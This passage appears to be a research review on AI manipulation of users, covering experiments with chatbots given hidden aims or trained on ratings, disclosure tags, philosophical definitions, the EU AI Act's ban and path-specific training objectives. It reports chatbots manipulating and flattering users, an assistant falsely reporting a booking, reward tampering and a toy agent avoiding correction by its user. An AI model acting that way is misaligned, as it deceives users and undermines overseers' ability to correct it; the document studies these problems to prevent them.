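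The paper's summary says the models underestimated the size of the shifts, but without profiles some overestimated the average change. The true average was 3.3 points, while GPT-4o predicted 2.0, DeepSeek-V3.1 3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.5 and Llama 3.1 70B 6.1. More importantly, the predictions missed by 14 to 17 points on average. People's ratings typically moved about 16 points in one direction or the other, so a program that always predicted no change would have had about the same average error. The models can pick out conversations that are somewhat more likely to have changed a person's mind, but their estimates of the effect on any one user are far from accurate. Newer models may do better.

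### Telling users what the chatbot is doing

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, October 2026) tested a chat window that points out manipulation as it happens. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appears under any reply that uses emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on the reply highlights the relevant phrase and shows the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve.

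The researchers had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. People's beliefs moved 15.3 points toward that aim without the disclosures and 3.3 points with them. People who saw the disclosures also rated the chatbot as much less ethical and reliable, and they were less willing to act on its advice, though that effect was smaller.

Some of the change in both groups may have had nothing to do with the chatbot. Each person chose from topics on which their initial ratings were low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer a second time. This wouldn't explain the 12-point difference between the groups.

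A more serious limitation is that every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative. A mid-conversation warning would probably make people doubt an honest adviser too, and the experiment can't show how much good advice they would reject. In both groups, participants trusted AI assistants in general less after learning about the manipulation at the end of the study.

The tags were also based on unusually good information, because the chatbot had to choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that plan. Smith and colleagues had tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with scores of 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels matched theirs little better than chance, with scores of 0.01 to 0.11, so they gave up on that approach. The interface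 therefore depends on a chatbot that reports its own manipulation, and a company that wanted to manipulate its users would have no reason to provide one.

Even with the tags on the screen, people went along with the chatbot in about 40 percent of their messages. They argued with what it said in 28 percent and questioned its motives in fewer than 5 percent. Those who resisted less tended to shift more toward the hidden aim, although people who found the advice convincing would have argued less anyway.

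### Advertising and assistants that act for the user

In the experiments with hidden aims, the models were given a reason to manipulate in a written instruction. Anyone with access to the instructions can read it, and deleting it should remove the aim. In the training experiment, the model learned to manipulate without such an instruction. What it learned is spread through its weights, and its developer may not know about it. To find the problem, a tester has to try the model on the kinds of users it has learned to exploit, and usually only the developer has the training conversations that show who those users are.

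An advertiser could secretly instruct a chatbot to favour one brand of running shoe, giving it a hidden aim like those in the experiments. Judging by how little the tactics added in the trial by Sabour and colleagues, the chatbot wouldn't need a sales script. A regulator could demand to see the instructions or require the chatbot to disclose them. But the disclosures that worked so well identified particular phrases and explained their purpose, so a small "sponsored" label may not protect people nearly as much.

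Suppose the company then trains the chatbot by rewarding it for sales. The instructions might say only to mention the shoes when relevant, while the chatbot learns in training that customers who worry about their weight buy more when it plays on that worry. The instructions would no longer show how the chatbot sells. A flat fee for each mention would avoid rewarding the chatbot for closing a sale, but would still reward it for bringing up shoes.

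The booking experiment is the closest guide for assistants that act on a user's behalf. The user can't see most of what such an assistant does, so their final rating depends on what they believe it did. A developer could instead reward the assistant according to the airline's records, so that a false claim of success would earn no reward. The assistant might still gain by talking the user out of the trip, if failed bookings count against it and abandoned ones don't.

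An assistant that can spend money and has a hidden aim of favouring a sponsor may not need to persuade anyone, because it can buy the sponsor's ticket itself. An interface that highlights manipulative phrases would then have nothing to flag. The user would learn more from seeing the other tickets on offer, their prices, and who paid the assistant's maker.

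## When influence counts as manipulation

An assistant that buys its sponsor's ticket without telling the user has cheated the user but hardly manipulated them, because the purchase doesn't depend on changing what the user believes or wants. If the assistant talks the user into choosing that ticket, that can fairly be called manipulation. The label matters legally because the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative techniques and leaves most other influence alone. But a definition that covered every system with an incentive to influence people would be too broad, since it would include the robot that taught children long division.

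### Four criteria for software

Carroll and colleagues define incentive, intent, covertness and harm so that each can apply to a system without assuming it thinks like a person.

A system has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so raises the reward, or lowers the error score, that it receives during training. Some definitions of manipulation between people similarly require that the manipulator benefits.

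A system has intent if we can understand the pattern of its behaviour as the result of reasoning or planning about some objective. This separates a regular strategy from a fluke, such as a system misleading someone while trying out actions at random. Carroll and colleagues also describe two stricter tests. In Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner's test, roughly, a system intends an action if it performed the action, could have done something else, and had no option that was better according to its own model of the world. In the test from Henry Ashton, one of Carroll's co-authors, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

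The table-clearing robot that fumbles bottles easily passes the test from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, because anyone with access to its planner can read off the expected scores. The result of Ashton's test is more awkward, because the robot can't observe trust and so, strictly speaking, doesn't intend to lower the person's trust. It does intend for the person to take the wine glass, which it can observe.

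A chatbot trained on ratings has no planner to inspect. Researchers could instead change how its actions affect people and check whether it adapts in a way that preserves its influence. Kasirzadeh and Evans proposed a test of this kind for recommenders, a comparison using simulated users whose preferences can't change.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, a person who knows about the influence and meaningfully agrees to it has been persuaded, and one who knows and doesn't agree has been coerced. Covertness is hard to measure, partly because asking people whether a system influenced them can prompt them to say yes. It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of. They may not know how the system was trained, how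 it picks its replies, or that a system is involved at all. In the trials of chatbots with hidden aims, people knew they were talking to an AI but didn't know its aims.

Carroll and colleagues discuss a definition of harm by which an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. Whether an action counts as harmful then depends on what would have happened instead. The planner that fumbled bottles left the person about 0.3 points better off than the trust-maximizing planner did. But it left them 1.4 points worse off than if they had cleared the table alone, and up to 4.3 points worse off than with a robot that could give a warning about the glass and be believed.

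One could also count the loss of rational deliberation as a harm in itself. Carroll and colleagues mention changes to the default on organ donor forms, which greatly increase registrations because people tend to stay with the default. Many would call that beneficial, but someone who values deliberation could call it harmful even if every donor was content.

### Four accounts from philosophy

These criteria draw on accounts of manipulation between people, which disagree about what makes it wrong.

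Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum hold that manipulation is hidden influence. Their definition, which Carroll and colleagues quote, requires the influence to be intentional and covert, and to work by "targeting and exploiting" people's "decision-making vulnerabilities". Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, call this the most influential view in the field, but object that people can know they are being manipulated. Their example is a guilt trip. When a host sighs that they will just have to eat alone, the attempt to cause guilt is barely hidden.

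A defender can reply that the host does hide something, for example that the sadness is exaggerated. But if the sadness is real and the guest sees exactly what is going on, the defender has to call the guilt trip something other than manipulation. Carroll and colleagues would call it coercion if the guest doesn't agree to the pressure. Elsewhere, though, they describe coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and the guest can still go home, so the guilt trip seems to be a real counterexample. Covertness is common in manipulation and is useful evidence of it, but it isn't essential.

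On another view, manipulation bypasses a person's reason. A case from Carroll and colleagues is hard to explain on this view. If you want to stop someone boarding a plane, you can tell them about recent crashes that really happened. The listener then reasons from true facts to a bad decision, so you haven't bypassed their reasoning. The usual reply is to widen the view to include subverting reason, because the speaker picked the facts to mislead the listener. Defenders of the wider view then have to explain why graphic pictures of the effects of smoking seem acceptable, although they work on feelings and may provide no new information. Perhaps they can, because the pictures help smokers feel the force of a risk they already have reason to avoid.

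Robert Noggle argues that a manipulator tries to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that are faulty by the manipulator's own standards. Iago, for example, makes Othello jealous while knowing that Desdemona is faithful. This definition fits AI planners fairly well, because a researcher can compare the belief a robot induces with the robot's own estimate. In the table-clearing robot's model, the arm can move bottles well, but the robot's plan works by making the person doubt that it can.

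But suppose the robot could stage a failure that lowered the person's confidence only about the wine glass. The person would then hold a correct belief, but the robot would have tricked them into it. The best reply is that a belief based on staged evidence is faulty even when it is true. This reply is convincing, but it means the account has to judge how people form their beliefs as well as what they believe.

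Michael Klenk regards manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the influencer wants an effect and doesn't care whether the method shows the other person good reasons. Manipulation in this sense doesn't require secrecy or malice. This account fits training on thumbs-up ratings well, because the reward is the same whether a reply earned its rating with good reasons or with flattery.

The navigation app that builds trust to save time is a problem for Klenk's account. It used a small, honest detour when that was the best way to win the driver's trust, and a false banner when that worked better. It was indifferent to good reasons both times, so on his account the honest detour seems to be manipulation too. Klenk's defender could accept this, since people also think less of a salesperson who tells the truth only because it sells. But then almost every system that maximizes a reward is a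 manipulator, even when it behaves impeccably. Indifference to good reasons seems to work better as a description of what is wrong with an objective than as a test of whether a particular action is manipulative.

### Six systems compared

This is how the four criteria apply to the main cases:

| System | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that fumbles bottles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the alternative |
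| Scout that gives bad advice | In its model of people | Yes | Yes | If people don't do the opposite |
| Robot that carries one plate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Long-horizon recommender | Yes, in simulations | Yes, in simulations | Usually | Depends on the baseline |
| Chatbot trained on ratings | Yes | Arguable | Mostly | Often |
| Chatbot with a hidden aim | Not from training | Yes | Yes | Depends on the aim |

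Only the plate carrier clearly meets all four criteria. Even there, covertness is a matter of degree, because a suspicious partner knows the robot might be pretending.

The chatbot with a hidden aim is the most obvious manipulator in the table, but it has no incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense. Its aim came from a sentence in its instructions, and it received no reward for steering people toward a bad purchase. A regulator who looked only for training incentives would approve it. The company that wrote the sentence usually has something to gain, so an investigation should cover the operator's incentives as well as the system's.

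In the scout example, the incentive to give bad advice and the harm occur in different cases. The robot has a real incentive when people do the opposite of what it says, but then its bad advice helps them. When people merely ignore advice, the robot does harm by acting on an incentive that exists only in its mistaken model of them.

Whether the chatbot trained on ratings has intent depends on how much planning intent requires. Nobody gave it a plan, but it targeted exploitable users too consistently for this to be chance.

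The criteria also conflict in the case of the robot that pulled a table the wrong way so that its partner would push harder. The robot had the incentive and planned the effect, and its partner didn't know. But both ended up better off, so this would not be manipulation if the definition required harm.

That seems a reason to leave harm out of the definition of manipulation. The pull helped only if the partner learned from it, and whether a robot manipulates someone shouldn't depend on how fast that person learns. It is clearer to say that the robot manipulated its partner in both cases and then ask whether the benefit justified it. A law may still reasonably penalize only manipulation that does harm.

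Some of the influence in the earlier cases is too open to count as manipulation. When the simulated car slows down to block another driver, the driver sees what is happening but has few ways to avoid it, which is closer to coercion. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine or recommender could also exert coercive power by hiding some options from a user who depends on it. This kind of coercion describes the sponsored assistant better than manipulation does.

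### Disclosure, approval and accidents

Influence can work despite a warning, as it did on most participants in the UC Merced experiment, so manipulation is not only a matter of secrecy.

In its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the European Commission notes that the Act's prohibition on manipulation also covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. It adds that a chatbot or deepfake might distort people's behaviour even if a notice tells them it is artificial. But it accepts a language course that uses subliminal techniques if the system is transparent and users freely consent.

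These positions are compatible if what matters is whether people can act on the information. A learner who is told about the subliminal cues can decline the course, and a user who sees a sentence tagged with its tactic and aim can discount it. A mention of "personalized persuasion" in the terms of service gives people neither option, so the influence is still manipulative even though it has technically been disclosed.

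People may also approve of influence afterwards. A patient who learns that a rehabilitation robot unbalanced the pendulum on purpose might be glad it did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask users in advance how much time they want to spend there next month, and ask after a change whether users approve of it. They add that some of the answers will conflict with the platform's interests.

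If someone approves afterwards of how they were influenced, that is evidence about whether it harmed them, but it doesn't change whether the influence was hidden. It is weak evidence if the person doesn't know what happened. Most participants in the study by Sabour and colleagues described the manipulative advisers as helpful, but in the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people trusted AI assistants less once they had learned about the manipulation. A system that can change what people want may also produce the approval.

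Harmful influence can arise without an influence incentive. A language model learns to predict text, including novels in which characters manipulate each other, and may later produce similar lines in a conversation. Imitating those lines lowered its error score in training whether or not they affected any reader, so the model gained nothing by changing anyone's mind. The myopic recommender that pushed simulated users toward new tastes as a side effect is another example.

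People may be just as badly off when a system manipulates them without an incentive to do so. A definition based on incentives would exclude these cases, and one based only on effects would not distinguish them from strategic manipulation. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Changing the reward won't remove manipulative habits that a model picked up from novels, and filtering them out of the training data is difficult because manipulation can be subtle. The lack of an incentive doesn't excuse designers, either. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems, however unpredictable those systems become.

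### What the AI Act prohibits

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to impose penalties since that August, according to the law firm Paul Weiss's *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). Paul Weiss still expects authorities and courts to find the guidelines persuasive.

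The prohibition has four conditions, and all of them must hold.

The Act's ban applies only if a company places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it. Research before release is exempt, so the Act would not forbid the experiment in which Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt. The ban covers general-purpose chatbots, and the European Commission expects their makers to take proportionate measures against manipulation they can reasonably foresee.

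The system must also use a subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive technique. The Commission's examples of subliminal techniques include images shown too briefly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques are "designed or objectively aim[ed]" to influence behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy, and they typically exploit biases or other psychological weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing what they do.

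Next, the technique must have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. This means that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and that they make one they would not otherwise have made. Authorities normally consider the average member of the group that the system targets. That would be a poor test for a chatbot that misleads 2 percent of its users and treats the others well. However, the Commission allows authorities to consider specific individuals when manipulation is highly personalized. (A neighbouring prohibition, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation. Loneliness doesn't qualify there, but exploiting it can fall under Article 5(1)(a).)

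Finally, the distorted behaviour must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and can fall on someone other than the user. The European Commission considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. But the effect on individuals must always be significant. A feed that made a hundred million people slightly angrier would therefore probably not meet this condition, even if the total effect on a country's politics was large.

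This last condition excludes several of the six systems, because carrying two plates or taking over a wine glass doesn't cause significant harm. The scout could qualify if someone walked into danger on its advice, unless it was a military system, which the Act doesn't cover. A chatbot might qualify if it sold people a ruinous investment, but probably not if it steered them toward slightly overpriced shoes.

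The chatbot trained on ratings comes closest to one of the Commission's examples. In that example, a company's well-being chatbot is supposed to support a healthy lifestyle but exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water. The company would break the law, even if it never intended any of this, if it could expect some users to follow the advice and suffer harm such as a heart attack, and it took no suitable precautions.

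Recommenders fit less well, because the article refers to behaviour and decisions. When the Act was still a draft, Franklin and colleagues pointed out that a system could change people's preferences long before it changed their behaviour. They proposed adding preferences to the text, but the final version of Article 5(1)(a) does not mention them. The Commission has narrowed this gap by counting effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, and by accepting that psychological harm can build up over time. An authority would still have to connect a gradual change in taste to a decision, and the decision to a significant harm, which studies of real feeds have not yet done.

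### Does a learned incentive make a technique purposeful?

The European Commission's view is that either a company's intent to distort behaviour or the effect of distorting it is enough. However, the word "purposefully" describes the technique, not the distortion, and a company could argue that a technique has no purpose unless a person chose it.

The Commission rejects this argument. It says the prohibition covers systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. A system may learn to do this from data full of manipulation, for which the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues, or it may learn to game human feedback. The system can also have an implicit objective of its own that nobody programmed. "Merely incidental" behaviour is exempt, as long as the company has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

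On this reading, a learned incentive can satisfy "purposefully", but only once the system acts on it. A path in a diagram that runs through the user's mind isn't a technique, and a company may train a recommender to maximize return visits without breaking this law. The path may still matter as evidence of what the company could have foreseen. After the experiments with simulated users and the GPT-4o update of April 2025, a company that trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings could hardly claim that flattery was unforeseeable.

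The Commission doesn't say exactly what makes behaviour incidental, but the intent criterion could help. If a chatbot encourages harmful plans only in users who reward it, the behaviour isn't incidental. A manipulative line from a novel that appears once in a million conversations probably is. Franklin and colleagues proposed a similar approach for the draft. They suggested looking for a system that earns reward by pursuing an outcome through a specific action, while people are largely unaware of how it is trying to change them.

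A court might still side with the company. The Commission wants the prohibitions in Article 5 read narrowly because they carry the highest fines. The company's lawyers could also cite an amendment from July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a prohibition on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It covers systems intended to produce such material, and also systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". The lawyers could argue that lawmakers explicitly described unintended behaviour when they wanted to prohibit it.

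The Commission's reading still seems better. If "purposefully" required a human purpose, a company could protect itself by not finding out what its chatbot had learned. Other areas of law differ on whether intent is required, though. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

The word "purposefully" may not matter for some systems. The European Commission treats deceptive techniques as a separate category, so a chatbot that falsely reports a successful booking needs no purpose for its lie to count, while one that talks the user out of the trip with true remarks about the weather would have to be purposefully manipulative. The subliminal category could also be broader than its name suggests. The Commission says it covers influence when people are unaware of how it works or how it affects their opinions, and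 gives the example of a system that alters people's perception of time, which could describe an endless video feed. Significant harm would still have to follow in all of these cases.

### Enforcement by late 2026

The July amendments did not suspend or postpone the existing prohibitions, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The new prohibition on sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026. That day, the European Commission published draft guidelines on the new prohibition to complement the 2025 guidelines, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

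The EU's prohibition on manipulation seems to be largely untested. It had applied for twenty months by October 2026, when Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described a different matter as the first test of the EU's AI rules.

National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. But users rarely have such grounds, because successful manipulation looks to them like good advice. The best evidence is inside companies, in training conversations and internal tests. McNeil (2026) reports in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office, reserves the right to interview companies' staff during investigations, and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The Commission also lists harmful manipulation among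 the systemic risks that its rules address.

Even a cooperative company might not have the evidence. Carroll and colleagues cite the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who warns that companies that personalize everything may be unable to reconstruct what a particular customer saw. If a chatbot misled only some users, an authority would need to compare the replies those users received with the replies everyone else got.

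## Objectives that ignore effects passing through the user's mind

Laws against manipulation mostly apply after a system has influenced people, when the evidence may be hard to find. A designer can act earlier, by training the system on an objective that gives it nothing to gain from changing its users' minds. Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2022 that the objective exclude effects that pass through the user's mental state, since leaving the state itself out of the reward is not enough. Their system still predicts what users will click on, but it gets no credit for clicks won by changing users' tastes.

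### Delicate state and stability

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easily harmed by deliberate action). Everything else is robust state, which the system may influence in whatever way its reward encourages.

A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no defensible ranking of people's political beliefs, or it may be wrong to build one into software. Designers may not trust themselves to write down a ranking even if one exists. The law may forbid the obvious reward, as when it would let a trading system profit from moving a market price. A reward can also be clear but unenforceable, because a system that can rewrite its own reward function can delete the penalty for doing so. Institutions sometimes want to keep roles separate, which is why judges are supposed to apply the law without weighing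 the political consequences.

Removing a system's incentive to control a delicate state makes the system safe only if the state is also stable, meaning that actions taken for other purposes are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed the right way in the right places but survives random fumbling and even use as a mallet. Similarly, making programmers type a repository's name before they delete it prevents accidents but won't stop a saboteur.

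They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and many influences pull them in different directions. The experiment on X's feed gives some reason to doubt this, because people's policy priorities shifted slightly with no sign of a strategy behind the shift.

### Scoring an action as if taste had not responded

The path-specific objective takes its name from the paths in a causal influence diagram. It counts the effect of a recommendation along the path that leads straight to clicks and discards the effect along the path through taste. To compute it, the designer picks a default action and forecasts how the user's taste would develop after it. The system then gives each action a the score

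score(a) = E[ total reward if the system takes a, but taste follows the course it would take under the default action ]

and picks the action with the highest score. The calculation also needs an assumption about later steps, for which Farquhar and colleagues use the policy that the system currently expects to follow. Indirect routes have to go too. If a recommendation makes someone use the app more, and heavier use changes their taste, the objective ignores that change as well. No path then runs from the decision through taste to the reward, so the system has no instrumental control incentive on taste.

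Suppose a recommender chooses between item A and item B, and one more step follows. Item A pays 1 now and 1 later. Item B pays 0.8 now, but it shifts the user's taste so that the next step pays 2. The default action is A:

| | Reward now | Reward later | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Item B | 0.8 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Item B, if it paid 1.2 now | 1.2 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

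The ordinary objective picks B. The path-specific objective holds the user's taste to the course it would take under A, so B's later reward counts as 1 instead of 2, which makes A the better choice. The ordinary objective would pick B if B gave any reward now, but the path-specific objective picks B only if it gives more reward than A with the user's present taste.

If B's immediate reward were 1.2, B would score highest under both objectives and would shift the user's taste just as much as before. Ignoring effects that pass through the user's mind removes the incentive to change the user's taste, but it doesn't prevent the change. At the next step, the recommender would observe the new taste and recommend items that match it.

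Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They think having no incentive is often better, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. A penalty on preference shift, by contrast, gives the system a reason to keep people near a baseline.

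The distinction also affects what a system can be said to intend. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that, under its definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through the outcome to its reward. By that standard, a recommender with a path-specific objective doesn't intend to change anyone's taste even when it does. A company might use this to argue that its technique was not purposeful, though that wouldn't help a user whose taste has shifted.

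### Barging someone into the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the objective with an agent on its way to an ice-cream cone. If it goes the long way, the ice cream melts and the agent earns a reward of only 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the agent can push them into the river to get past.

An ordinary agent barges the person out of the way and collects a reward of 10. The person's position is delicate, so the path-specific agent plans as if the person will stay on the path whatever the agent does. Under that assumption barging gains nothing, so the agent goes the long way.

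A penalty of 11 points for barging would work just as well here. Farquhar and colleagues use that penalty only to check the results, and under it the ordinary agent scores −1 and the path-specific agent scores 1. Their method is meant for cases in which nobody knows what the penalty should be, such as changes to political beliefs.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested an agent that acts at random one time in ten, so it occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short way, because the path is clear. They regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. But the agent also walks past someone in a river, since its objective gives it no more reason to pull people out than to push them in. Likewise, if a recommender's suggestions happen to make a user more extreme, a path-specific objective gives it no reason to undo the change.

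### How training can reveal a hidden incentive

Farquhar and colleagues took their recommender test from Krueger and colleagues, who had studied how changing only the training method can make a system start influencing its users.

Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the system's performance, and hidden if the system would not learn that behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training. For example, a recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, by making its users more predictable, or by driving away the ones who are hard to predict. If it is trained only on the accuracy of its current prediction, it may never learn that changing its audience improves its accuracy.

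They built two small tests to find out which training methods keep such incentives hidden. In one, the system predicts two random numbers that each average zero. The best prediction is zero for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other easier to predict next time.

In the other test, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its present reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, compared with −0.5 for one that always defects. The designers want an agent that considers only its present reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as failure because it means that the agent has learned to give up present reward for later reward.

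Learners trained with ordinary methods almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues also tried population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often failed both tests. A learner that switches to defecting does better than the cooperators for one step and worse from then on, so selection tends to remove it, even though no learner's own objective includes later steps.

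This can also happen without selection between learners. Q-learning with a one-step horizon cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, though only from a starting point chosen to make this possible. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated. Rewards are already high then because of the earlier move, but the agent credits the benefit to the present one.

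A company does something similar to population-based training if it runs several versions of a recommender and keeps the one with the best monthly figures. This selects for long-term effects, even if each version optimizes over a single step.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves every learner to a different copy of the environment at each step, so that another learner collects the benefit of any investment. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to close to the level of ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement after every step, in which agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

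### The same test with a path-specific objective

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever topic the site puts at the top of the page, and they visit more often if they like what they see. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks.

Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among recommenders with more than 60 percent accuracy, those trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones that were not. Context swapping did not help. Each copy of the site had developed its own audience, so what a recommender learned in one copy could be wrong in the next.

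Farquhar and colleagues ran the simulation again with users' interests as the delicate state. They treated loyalty as robust, on the assumption that a site shouldn't try to change what people like but may win more visits by serving them well. They changed only the score that population-based training used to select recommenders. Instead of judging each recommender by users' current interests, the score used the interests that users would have had on an assumed course. They tried three such courses:

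| Baseline | Assumed course of users' interests |
|---|---|
| Fixed state | Interests stay as they were at the start |
| State baseline | Each user type's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular at every step |
| Policy baseline | Interests develop as they would under random recommendations |

Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the change in users' interests, the policy baseline slightly more than the others. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15 percent longer. Context swapping looked better at first because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and users' interests ended up changing more.

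Interests still drifted under every version. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because these simulated users come to like whatever they see. Interests drift faster when a user sees the same topic repeatedly, and an accurate recommender tends to repeat topics. Farquhar and colleagues take this to show that removing the incentive doesn't make a system safe when the delicate state is unstable.

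The mix of users also changed as fast as before. Farquhar and colleagues intended this, because they had classed loyalty as robust. But a recommender trained this way can still gain by driving away unpredictable users, which Krueger and colleagues had listed among the things that can go wrong.

### Rocks, diamonds and earlier proposals

Farquhar and colleagues argue that several earlier safety proposals are special cases of their objective. The clearest examples concern reward tampering, where the delicate state is the system's own reward function.

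*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a simulated agent that is supposed to collect diamonds but is initially rewarded for collecting rocks. If the agent visits its user, the user corrects the reward function. The agent can also change the function by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary agent changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

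One proposed solution is for the agent to judge future events by the reward function it has now, which corresponds to holding the delicate state fixed. The result depends on whether the agent plans for being corrected. If it takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it plans as if no correction will come, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds. Similarly, a recommender that judged everything by a user's present taste, but knew it would later serve whatever taste the user then had, could gain by keeping that taste from changing.

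Another solution, called a policy baseline, uses the reward function that the user would have taught the agent if it had followed a safe policy, such as going straight to the user and staying there. However, the agent may then ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy.

The approach is related to work by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), which studies systems that act on a reward function while still learning it. They call the learning process unriggable if the system can't steer it toward a reward function that is easier to satisfy. They call it uninfluenceable if it works by learning facts about the environment, and they show that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Such a system could still mistreat its user, and *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* gives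 the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences.

Farquhar and colleagues' framework also includes decoupled approval and context swapping. In decoupled approval, the feedback concerns a different action from the one the system took. They explain that context swapping only weakens the incentive, because each learner eventually returns to an environment it has already influenced.

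The comparison shows that the earlier proposals rely on an unacknowledged assumption that the delicate state is stable. This is plausible for a reward function stored on a computer, since moving rocks around is unlikely to rewrite it by accident, but much less plausible for people's tastes, which respond to what a recommender shows them.

### Ignoring the harm along with the gain

Ordinary objectives sometimes give a system a useful incentive to take its effects on people into account, and the path-specific objective can remove that incentive. An item C added to the two-step example shows how. C is clickbait that earns 1.1 points now but disappoints the user so much that the next step earns nothing. Under the ordinary objective, the system doesn't recommend C, because item A earns 2 points. If the user's disappointment counts as delicate, C scores 1.1 + 1 = 2.1 under the path-specific objective,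 and the system recommends it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* makes this point about an objective it treats as similar to the path-specific one, which judges everything by the preferences people would have had without the system. In a comparable example, a system with that objective chooses clickbait. In another example, a man called Derek wants to become a poet but would be unhappy as one. A system that judges Derek's life by the preferences he would have had if left alone scores well by encouraging him to write poetry, including at all the later steps when the real Derek hates it.

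A designer can deal with clickbait by classing users' trust in the service as robust, much as Farquhar and colleagues did with loyalty. Disappointing people then counts against the system, but the system can also gain by building trust through any method that works. Derek's case is harder because the change that makes him unhappy is in the preferences the designer wanted to protect.

Path-specific objectives also remove useful influence. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tested these objectives in two small games. In a war game, a strong or weak player decides whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent watches before deciding whether to attack. The player earns 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its strength. Retreating suits a weak player but invites an attack, so a weak player earns more by defending to appear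 strong. When the researchers removed the player's influence on the opponent during training, the player learned to retreat when weak instead of pretending to be strong.

In the other game, a player sees a hidden number and sends a signal to a partner, who bets on the number. The player usually earns points when the partner bets correctly, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the partner. Every point depends on the partner's decision, so the path-specific objective gave the player nothing to optimize, and it didn't learn. An AI tutor would have the same problem if its designer classed pupils' knowledge as delicate.

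Sahbane and colleagues had more success with shielding, in which a program checks each candidate policy for deception and keeps the best one that passes. The shielded player learned the best honest policy in both games. However, the program checked every possible situation, which would quickly become impractical in larger problems. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from and a definition of deception that a program can test, whereas the path-specific objective requires only a decision about which effects to ignore.

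### Knowing what taste would have done

The score depends on how a person's taste would have developed if the system had done something else. Experiments can determine this when the effects last only one step, but generally not when they last several.

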